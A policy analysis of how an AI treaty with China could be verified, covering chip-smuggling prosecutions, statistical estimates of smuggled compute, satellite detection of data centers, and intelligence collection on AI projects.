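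## What chip-smuggling cases prove about Chinese compute

A Chinese company required by treaty to declare its chips might own some that it is reluctant to report because they entered China in breach of American law. Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have brought cases over chips that they say reached, or may have reached, China this way. Critics of AI agreements cite these cases as evidence that China cheats, but supporters can answer that the cases exist because someone detected the cheating.

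### The rules in late 2026

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Exporters need a license to send such chips to China or to companies headquartered there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

Nvidia's H200 is a partial exception. Trump cleared it for sale to China in December 2025, with a 25% fee for the US government. Since January 2026 the Commerce Department has judged each application on its merits instead of presuming that it will refuse, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reported that by the end of May the department had approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips out of 3.4 million requested. But a Commerce official told Congress in July that shipments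 had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in foreign data centers. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a license for chips going to any data center that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. The rule also requires licenses for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates.

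### Four cases

In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers shipped to Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist (2025) value the servers at $390 million in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Prosecutors allege that the men deceived others about where the servers would end up, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. Proving this deception would not by itself prove that the servers reached China.

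The US Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper that December. Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman, and his company had pleaded guilty to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. About $50 million worth reached China. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* reports that agents stopped a shipment of 32 chips in Atlanta in February 2025. It also reports that in May, in a related case, an undercover agent watched a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment there the next day.

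The largest case became public in March 2026, when prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, including a co-founder, Wally Liaw. A company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China, according to Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026). A contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in the autumn, as The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reported. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man is still at large. Super Micro is not a defendant. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says the servers reportedly went to Alibaba, which denies receiving them.

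In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people over 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

| Case | Public since | Total involved | Part that prosecutors say reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | February 2025 | $390 million | unclear |
| Operation Gatekeeper | December 2025 | $160 million | about $50 million |
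| Super Micro | March 2026 | $2.5 billion | at least $510 million |
| Taiwan | August 2026 | 130 servers | 74 servers |

Headlines usually give the total, so they tend to overstate how much compute prosecutors have traced to China. In the Super Micro case, though, the $510 million covers only a few weeks in spring 2025, and the indictment says most of the servers the company ordered went to China.

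The dates in these cases are some evidence of how likely smuggling is to be detected in time to matter. Hsu's first shipment left in November 2024, and agents intercepted chips three months later, but the public didn't learn of it until December 2025. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, more than two years before anyone was charged. Officials had become suspicious before the charges and put a hold on shipments to the buyer. A government monitoring a treaty would probably also know more than the newspapers.

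In the Super Micro case, the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises in August 2025, but prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China. They say the defendants then set out to deceive a Commerce Department inspector in December. David Sacks had called this kind of check "very easy". If the allegations are true, a treaty inspector would need to test the machines as well as count them.

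### Renting instead of smuggling

Dodge and Hochberg cite a Reuters review of more than fifty Chinese tenders, which found at least eleven entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services. A tender is a request, so it does not prove that the buyer got access. The review also does not provide a rate for China as a whole, because the tenders were not a random sample of Chinese institutions' purchases.

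The tenders do show that the demand existed and that buyers did not mind saying so while renting was legal. Now that large rentals need an American license, some buyers may stop advertising for them, and outsiders would lose a source without any change in what the buyers are doing. (Military tenders raise further problems of their own.)

If a treaty capped only the chips inside China, a Chinese company could stay under the cap and train its models on rented chips in Malaysia. The American government would have a better chance of detecting this than of detecting training inside a Chinese data center. Under the new rule, it expects exporters to obtain records of a foreign data center's customers and of who owns those customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to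 disclose their chip imports and power use.

### From known cases to a total

As with any count of known violations, the total depends on the detection rate, here the share of smuggled chips that investigators find:

**total = known chips ÷ detection rate**

If investigators have found 10,000 smuggled chips, the total is 20,000 if they catch 50% and 200,000 if they catch 5%. A rise in cases could mean more smuggling or more policing. In 2025 the export control agency had only six officers to cover China, India and the rest of East, South and Southeast Asia. With sixty, it would presumably have found more smuggled chips even if the amount of smuggling had stayed the same.

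The known smuggling cases don't give a reliable minimum for the compute that has reached China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists a dozen cases from 2024 and 2025 that add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, account for nearly nine-tenths of this. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may be in China or somewhere else. Epoch AI calls its total neither a floor nor a ceiling, because some of the allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have arrived.

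Epoch AI uses a detection rate of 10–80%, with a middle value of 25%. It based this partly on estimates that investigators find about 25% of tax evasion and 33% of corporate fraud, but chip smuggling could easily be harder or easier to detect. After discounting the weaker allegations and adding a second estimate based on sales inside China, it concludes that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute.

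Ecologists estimate fish populations by taking two samples and counting the fish that appear in both. The same method could in principle be used for smuggled chips. Suppose reporters find 10,000 chips, prosecutors independently find 10,000, and 2,500 are on both lists. The prosecutors found a quarter of the reporters' chips, so they probably found about a quarter of all smuggled chips, which puts the total at about 40,000. The Financial Times found more than $1 billion in sales of smuggled chips in China over a few months of 2025, but Epoch AI can't tell how many of those chips also appear in the Super Micro indictment. The two lists also aren't independent, because reporters and prosecutors follow each other's work.

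### How CNAS simulated the market

Grunewald and Fist instead tried to estimate chip smuggling in 2024 from the size of the market. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with uncertain inputs drawn at random from ranges that seem plausible. If the ranges are sensible, the spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is.

The researchers modeled two pathways. In the first, many dealers sell banned chips inside China, so the total is the number of dealers times what each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had reported about 70 dealers and verified 25. The researchers' own search of three Chinese websites found 132 listings, some probably fake. They used a range of 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month.

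The estimate depends most on the range for sales per dealer. The news reports they collected suggested an average of roughly 200 chips per dealer per year, the bottom of their range. With about 75 dealers, that comes to 15,000 chips a year. The geometric mean of the range's two ends is about 1,565 chips per dealer, which gives roughly 118,000. They had reason to go higher, because reporters had described single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. Still, most of the estimate comes from assuming that dealers sell far more than the typical report suggests.

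The other pathway covers a smaller number of buyers who place larger orders. Here the simulation gave a median of 18,000 chips a year, with a 95% interval of 1,600 to 200,000, so the true figure could plausibly be about eleven times higher or lower than the median. This pathway would hardly matter at 1,600 chips a year, but at 200,000 it alone would exceed the median for all smuggling. An official who quotes 18,000 without the interval makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

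Grunewald and Fist estimate that the two pathways together accounted for between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. That could be 1% to 40% of the training compute China acquired that year. In an earlier paper for CNAS (2023), they guessed that only hundreds of chips, or perhaps the low thousands, would reach China in 2023, and they put the median for a serious smuggling effort in 2024 at 12,500. They raised that median more than tenfold after new press reports. Some of the increase is surely real, but the estimate also depends on how hard journalists look for smuggling.

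Such estimates are too imprecise to verify a cap on China's total stock of chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That matches the official figure of 1,882 exaflops if officials count at 16-bit precision, but the match may be a coincidence. Because the number of smuggled chips is uncertain by more than a million, China could omit 300,000 chips from a declaration and the total would still look consistent with the evidence.

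A much smaller amount of smuggling would undermine a strict treaty. Epoch AI believes 1,776 H100s reached China in Hsu's case, which is one of the smaller ones. If those chips ran as efficiently as DeepSeek's did, they could in under three weeks reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations set in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### Why both camps have a point

Investigators can miss most smuggled chips and still be likely to discover that smuggling is happening. Suppose each shipment has only a 5% chance of exposure, independently of the others. A network that sends twenty shipments then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of having at least one exposed. Once investigators catch a repeat offender, they can often trace earlier shipments. The American government therefore knows beyond reasonable doubt that restricted chips reach China, but it does not know how many to within a factor of five.

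This suggests that a treaty violation that needs a steady flow of foreign chips would probably be discovered, though perhaps years late and without anyone knowing its size. A single purchase for one hidden project would be much more likely to escape notice. The critics can also cite CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, which concludes that evasion is probably more common than suspected.

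### Evidence that depends on foreign suppliers

Nearly all the evidence comes from outside China. Hsu bought his chips from a supplier in North Carolina. Super Micro's servers were American too, and prosecutors in Singapore and Taiwan brought the other two cases. All three places have police who can seize goods, courts that can demand records, and defendants who may cooperate for a shorter sentence. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments reportedly limit what American investigators can do inside China.

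American disclosures reveal legal Chinese chip orders as well as smuggling, contrary to the critics' assumption that they expose only Americans. In November the House Foreign Affairs Committee published how many chips the Commerce Department had approved for individual Chinese companies, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Neither company's accounts give such a figure. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) noted that the orders it listed were still marked "not shipped".

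Smuggling cases will provide weaker evidence about Chinese compute as China makes more of its own chips, because chips made and used in China need not pass through foreign customs. Outsiders could estimate the production of Huawei's best-known AI chips partly because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, had made millions of components for them. But by 2025, only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China had used Chinese chips in training, according to Grunewald and Fist, and McGuire still expects Chinese output in 2026 to be tiny by American standards.

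Suppose outsiders can trace 25% of China's foreign chips but only 5% of its domestic ones. If 90% of its chips are foreign, they can trace 23% of all its chips. If the foreign share falls to 30%, they can trace 11%. The Chinese government can speed up that shift. Maruccia (2025) reported in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that the government had allegedly told technology companies to stop using foreign AI chips.

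### Whose law, and whose promise

Chip smuggling is weak evidence of how likely the Chinese government is to cheat on a treaty (*p* in the earlier formula). McGuire treats it as part of an "aggressive campaign" by Beijing to steal American AI technology, and as a reason to doubt that China would keep an agreement. But China never promised to enforce American export controls. It objects to them, and selling restricted chips is not illegal there, according to Epoch AI. A Chinese company can therefore break American rules by buying a smuggled server without its government breaking a promise.

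The cases also reveal much more about traders than about the Chinese state. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that prosecutors in Hsu's case did not say whether any foreign government was involved. In 2023, CNAS thought independent entrepreneurs were driving the smuggling more than state-backed networks were, although it expected larger and more organized efforts later. Beijing clearly tolerates the trade, which is a reason to doubt that it would help enforce a rule it dislikes, but a treaty would contain rules it had accepted.

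Some of the people accused of breaking American law are US citizens. Hsu has admitted his part, while Liaw denies the charges against him. Dodge and Hochberg expect the rule of law to keep Americans in line "more or less", but Hsu acknowledged in writing that the chips needed a license and exported them anyway. American courts punished the breach, which supports the critics' view that American violations come to light, but the law did not prevent it.

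If a treaty required China to register its advanced chips, leaving a smuggled server off the register would be a Chinese breach, and American prosecutors' files could help prove it. But a company that registered the server honestly would give those prosecutors evidence against its supplier. To get a complete register, negotiators might have to offer an amnesty for chips already in China, which many in Congress would see as a reward for smuggling.

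## Whether a hidden data center could be found

Large numbers of chips missing from a treaty register would still need a building, electricity and cooling, all of which leave signs outside. The United States once used satellites to look for missile silos and radars. Today anyone can buy satellite images sharp enough to count the fans on a roof, and civilian researchers use them to look for data centers.

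### Counting fans

Epoch AI publishes a database of AI data centers, and its *Methodology* explains how it finds and measures them. Epoch AI first learns of most sites from news stories, company announcements, social media or other databases. For example, its researchers learned from the press that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. They searched images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings on it because they looked like an Amazon data center in Indiana.

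Three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or beside the walls, usually boxes with fans on top; rows of backup generators along the building; and an electrical substation nearby. Substations in the United States are usually in the open, while in China a building often covers them and only the cables show.

Documents provide details that the images don't show. American data centers normally need an air quality permit because their diesel generators pollute. The permit application gives the number and size of the generators, and sometimes includes blueprints and the owner's name. Companies also publish figures when it suits them.

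The cooling equipment matters most for measuring a site, because the electricity that chips use ends up as heat. Epoch AI's researchers studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and built a model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, size and fans. They then calculate the power available to the computing equipment:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

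The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW. Both figures measure cooling capacity, so the building's IT power is somewhat lower.

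Other estimates are less exact. Where the researchers had a reference value, such as a chip count, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. But they had adjusted the model using the same reference values, so it will probably be less accurate on new sites. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and says its estimates of cooling capacity could in theory be off by a factor of two.

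Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. The researchers at first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings because they have no obvious fans outside, although a single building can hold tens of thousands of chips.

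### From power to chips

A treaty would more likely limit chips than electricity, and the number of chips a site can power depends on their type. If a company hasn't disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from the owner and the date. The table shows five Chinese sites in Epoch AI's database. The figures come from its *Huawei Horinger*, *Alibaba Zhangbei* and *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*, and from its change log, *AI data centers updates*.

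| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 170 | 81,000 | 480 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 | 53,000 | 270 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 | 32,000 | 190 |
| Envision Galaxy Ulanqab | 118 | 48,000 | 410 |
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab (expected by end of 2026) | 221 | 123,000 | 560 |

An outsider who has found a site and measured its power well can still be wrong about its compute by a factor of nearly two, because compute also depends on which chips are inside. Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same power, but Horinger has two and a half times the compute. Epoch AI thinks that Zhangbei uses Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and that Horinger uses Huawei's chips. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because it had changed its mind about which chips were there, while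 its power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 MW.

Images are better at showing when a site was built. At Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, crews started clearing land in October 2023. In June 2025 Epoch AI judged that the first building was operating, partly because colored smears in the image showed that the fans were turning. Someone who spotted the land being cleared would have had about 20 months' warning.

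Images can also expose false claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes a company in the United Arab Emirates announcing in April 2025 that the steel structures of its new data center were complete. An image from that month showed that the foundations were still unfinished.

### Coverage in the two countries

When Epoch AI launched the database in November 2025, it covered 13 sites, all American, with about 15% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with 44% of the world's AI compute (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*). On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI put the share at 46%, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the increase came from researchers studying more sites. The share is a poor guide to the detection probability *d* for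 a hidden site, because most of the companies in the database were not trying to hide their sites.

Most of the 99 sites that Epoch AI listed in late November are in the United States, including 37 in Texas, Ohio, Virginia, Nebraska and Iowa. At least five are in China. Those five would together hold about 337,000 H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of the 1.9 million that Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies China had at the end of 2025. That share is well below the list's 46% coverage worldwide, even though Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States.

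Permits explain part of the difference in what outsiders can learn about American and Chinese data centers. Epoch AI says that rules on publishing permits vary within the United States and even more across the world, and that without them it has a less clear view of what a site will become, especially before construction starts. For one American site, OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, it could compare six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Outsiders may learn of an American data center from its paperwork, but may have to wait until construction starts to learn of a Chinese one. This supports the critics, although construction takes a year or two, so a monitor who spots a site when work begins can still find it before it is finished.

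Permits help the public recognize when a data center exceeds its limits. Elon Musk's company xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at its data center in Memphis, Tennessee, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In spring 2025, photographs from a specially arranged flight showed 35. Residents complained, and the company began removing the extra turbines. Satellite images could also have shown all 35, but the public needed the permit to know that this was too many. Chinese residents would be very unlikely to charter a plane to inspect a sensitive site.

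However, Chinese officials publicize much of what they build. In 2022 the government launched a national program of eight computing hubs and ten data center clusters and published a map of them (Hanso, 2025, *More Than Meets the AI*). The map includes Horinger, Wuhu and the area around Zhangbei. In September 2026 a local government announced that another building at Horinger had passed a completion check, which helped Epoch AI predict when the building would open.

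Local statistics can also show that there are more data centers to find, though not where they are. According to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026), the city of Ulanqab had attracted 84 data center projects by the end of 2025, and its internet data services used 4 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the first half of 2026, up 85% in a year. That averages about 920 MW. The two Ulanqab sites in the table would provide about 340 MW of IT power between them, and one of them opened only in November. Much of the electricity must have gone to other data centers, though many of those may run ordinary servers.

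Finding sites that the government puts on a map is weak evidence that anyone could find one it hides. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellites are much better for following construction at a known site than for discovering an unknown one.

### How small a site can get

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, try to work out how large a data center must be for outsiders to detect it. They start with sites that nobody is deliberately hiding.

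| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling seen from outside | Data centers of at least this power worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 10,000–30,000 |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents stands out because it needs heavy cooling for a small building, perhaps 2,000 square meters. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site a tenth as large has cooling equipment that looks normal for a commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can still detect most sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

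The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program that recognizes data centers in satellite images. The program identified every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. More effort might reveal smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may already be able to do better.

The program's success also seems to conflict with the Federation of American Scientists' doubts about finding sites from scratch. Part of the explanation may be that recognizing a data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. Koopmanschap and Barten report how many data centers the program missed but not how often it mistook other buildings for data centers. If it misidentified one building in a thousand, a search of ten million buildings would produce 10,000 false leads.

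Deliberate concealment makes detection harder at every size. Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 MW.

Whether a site of a given size matters depends on the treaty. Of the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷. The table shows how long a site would take to reach each limit if its chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's did while training V3.

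| Size (H100-equivalents) | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 weeks | 11 months | 93 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 5 weeks | 9 years |
| 100,000 | 8 hours | 3 days | 11 months |

A cheater would need a site with close to 100,000 H100-equivalents to break the loosest limit within a year, which is about the size that is difficult to hide. It could break the strictest limit by running 1,000 for five weeks in a building with cooling equipment like a supermarket's. The strictest limit would do the most to slow AI, but it would also be the hardest to verify by looking for buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten add that dangerous abilities will take less compute as algorithms improve, so negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit.

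### Counting chips instead of buildings

Another approach is to count all the AI chips ever made and subtract those whose owners are known. Whatever remains limits how much could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's figures, in which researchers traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, they attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners.

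Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

The bound is too loose to help much, since a million chips would be enough for about a hundred sites of the size at which detection starts to fail. It is also uncertain, because Epoch AI's totals rest on financial reports and analysts' estimates, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A 5% error in the 20.2 million would itself be a million chips. Knowing which company owns a chip also does not reveal where it is, and the 1.12 million chips attributed to China have no confirmed owner or address.

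Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if new chips were tracked from the factory, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before the treaty began.

### Several weak channels together

No single method has to find a hidden site alone. Suppose that satellite images have a 0.3 chance of revealing it, electricity records 0.4 and human sources 0.2. If the three methods fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

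**1 − 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.66**

These inputs are invented. A chance of 0.66 would exceed the deterrence threshold of 0.5 from the earlier example, although none of the three methods would alone.

There is some reason to expect the detection methods to be independent. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a building may look ordinary from above and still use a suspicious amount of electricity. But outsiders can't get electricity records without the power company's cooperation, which China would have to allow. Without the records, the combined chance of detection falls to 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.44, below the threshold. A treaty that gave inspectors access to these records could therefore determine whether a cheater is deterred.

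The methods may also fail together. A smaller site has less cooling, uses less power and employs fewer people, so all three methods are less likely to find it. A government that carefully hides one kind of evidence will probably hide the others carefully too. Suppose half of all hidden projects are careless, with detection chances of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.35, and half are careful, with chances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are still 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, but the chance that at least one method finds a project is now 0.57 overall, with 0.90 for a careless project and 0.23 for a careful one. A state that had decided to break a treaty with the United States would presumably be careful.

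### What an address leaves open

Suppose an American analyst finds a large, undeclared data center in Inner Mongolia. This would be a violation if a treaty required both countries to declare every large site. If the treaty instead restricted what developers may train, the building alone would not show a violation, because training a forbidden model gives off the same heat as training a permitted one.

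Even if a data center is found, it may not be clear whose it is. In October 2026 Epoch AI changed the chip owner at the Bayin site from the data center company VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)". American sites have the same problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from larger companies through deals that are often secret. Developers can also use chips remotely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that about 75% of the computing performance of AI supercomputers was in the United States and 15% was in China, but warned that a machine's location does not show who uses it.

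Baker and colleagues expect satellite images and open-source intelligence to work best when inspectors can visit suspect sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power (Scher, 2026, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*). An AI treaty could include the same right, but a government would have to be willing to use it, perhaps with no evidence beyond a photograph of cooling fans.

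### Research on a handful of chips

Scher focuses on the research ban in the draft treaty he wrote with colleagues. Without a ban, he argues, developers could make up for a limit on chips by finding better algorithms. But experiments on algorithms often need very little compute. He cites a study that found researchers had used less than eight H100-equivalents to develop about half of the innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

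Eight H100s use about a thousandth as much power as a site at the 10 MW limit. Scher calls clusters this small "effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find them all.

However, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually have to test them on more chips, where detection is easier. A hidden group might also want to use a large declared data center for the final training run. Inspectors there could review the training code for unpublished and undeclared methods. The group could still train on its own chips, but it would lose access to the largest clusters, making a new algorithm less valuable to it.

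People are easier to keep track of than small clusters, at least for now. Scher thinks perhaps tens of thousands of researchers worldwide could contribute to frontier development. He speculatively estimates that if governments made the forbidden research a crime, the effort going into it would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level. Most of that drop would come from researchers obeying the law, so the ban would do little to restrain a program the state itself had ordered.

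If AI systems take over much of the research, a secret project will need chips but hardly any people. Scher therefore considers secret data centers the hardest problem for a research ban. They could run both the experiments and the AI systems that design them.

Research on this scale is about equally hard to detect by physical monitoring in both countries, since eight chips in California are as hard to spot from space as eight in Hangzhou. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of uncovering secret projects, and for whistleblowers, at least, the country they live in matters a great deal.

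## What intelligence services collect, in both directions

A small research project doesn't need a conspicuous building or much power, so a government looking for one will probably depend on its spies. Critics of AI agreements assume that American spying cannot make up for Chinese secrecy. Outsiders have trouble testing this assumption because agencies hide their successes, and the public hears mostly about failures, leaks and what officials choose to announce. Either government could know much more or much less about the other's AI than its public statements suggest.

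### Orders, budgets and training logs

Human sources are people with inside access who pass on what they know. Signals interception means collecting calls, messages and other transmissions in transit. Cyber access means breaking into a network and copying its files. The table shows what each could reveal about a secret AI project if it worked.

| What a monitor wants to know | Human source | Signals interception | Cyber access |
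|---|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the project | Someone who attended the meeting | A careless call or message | Stored orders and minutes |
| What it costs | A finance officer | Messages to suppliers and banks | Accounts and invoices |
| Who works on it | Colleagues who notice who has left | Phones that turn up at a new site | Personnel and travel records |
| What the chips are computing | An engineer | Very little | Training logs |
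| What leaders intend | An adviser, often at second hand | Private conversations | Drafts, which may not match the decision |

A training log is the record that training software writes as it runs. It can show how many chips took part and for how long, which a satellite photograph of a data center can't. But it doesn't show why anyone ordered the run, and if the developer keeps it on a network with no outside connection, an agency would need an insider to carry a copy out.

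The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in SALT I not to interfere with each other's satellites. No government will make the same promise about foreign agents, so monitoring that relies on human sources can collapse without anyone breaking a treaty.

### The CIA's sources in China

American intelligence in China has collapsed this way before. *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video* (Cohen, 2026) reports that, starting in 2010, the United States lost a string of spies there during a two-year Chinese counterintelligence campaign. Rebuilding the network took years. If China is only about eight months behind in AI, as Chris McGuire estimates, it could develop a forbidden model from start to finish in even one year when the United States had no sources there.

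The CIA now recruits Chinese informants in public. In February 2026 it released a Mandarin video about a fictional army officer who contacts the agency after watching political loyalists replace capable commanders. Xi Jinping had just removed his top general, Zhang Youxia. In the text accompanying the video, the CIA also asks for information on science and advanced technology, according to Antena 3's *CIA încearcă să recruteze spioni dintre militarii lui Xi Jinping, pe YouTube*. In another video, the agency told potential informants not to use their own devices and to hide their location, Geo News' *CIA publishes recruitment video seeking informants from China* reported.

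CIA officials say the campaign has produced new sources, but they declined to give figures. "If the videos didn't work, we wouldn't be releasing more videos," one said in CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*. That is weak evidence, since the agency might also release videos to make Beijing suspect its own officers. The purges could push some officers toward the CIA and frighten others into silence. An army officer who volunteers may know nothing about what an AI company is training.

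Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told a conference in Washington on 8 September 2026 that information on AI, semiconductors and biotechnology sits mainly in China's private sector, or the closest thing China has to one, and that Chinese companies are therefore a legitimate target (Digi24's *China, desemnată oficial țintă pentru spionajul american. Anunțul adjunctului CIA*, citing the New York Times). American officials had long conceded in private, but seldom in public, that the line between security and economic espionage was blurred. Ellis also said the CIA was taking on its largest class of operations officers in 20 years (MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*).

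Beijing responded by likening the CIA to a bandit, according to CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026). The state-run Global Times' commentary *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China to prove* (2026) objected that by this logic Washington could spy on any industry in which China becomes competitive. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi had agreed to refrain from economic espionage, and the United States later accused China of breaking the agreement. Copying a company's files to check on a treaty is different from giving them to a competitor, but the company can't tell which a government has done.

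The best-documented American break-in at a Chinese technology company was at Huawei, the telecoms company. In March 2014 the New York Times and Der Spiegel, using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had entered Huawei's servers in Shenzhen, read executives' emails and looked for links to the Chinese military. American agencies could therefore get inside a major Chinese company more than a decade ago, but this does not show that they can get inside an AI developer today, and Chinese companies have had plenty of warning since.

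American companies sometimes see Chinese secrets by accident. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that a Chinese attacker had linked about twenty AI models to break into real organizations. Americans knew about it because the attacker had used Anthropic's models (Lohn, 2026, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*). A state project running on Chinese models would not be exposed this way.

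### Which accusations came with evidence

American officials made several claims about Chinese AI companies in 2025 and 2026 that seem to rest at least partly on intelligence.

| Claim | Who made it | What the public could examine |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek supports China's military and intelligence services (June 2025) | Unnamed State Department official | A count of procurement records |
| Alibaba supports Chinese military operations against American targets (November 2025) | White House memo | Press extracts |
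| Nvidia helped DeepSeek improve models that the Chinese military later used (January 2026) | John Moolenaar | A letter describing Nvidia documents |
| DeepSeek trained a model on banned Blackwell chips (February 2026) | Unnamed senior official | Nothing |

In the first case, the official told Reuters (2025) that procurement records for the military and its suppliers mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the count. The official also said DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get chips, but would not say whether it had succeeded.

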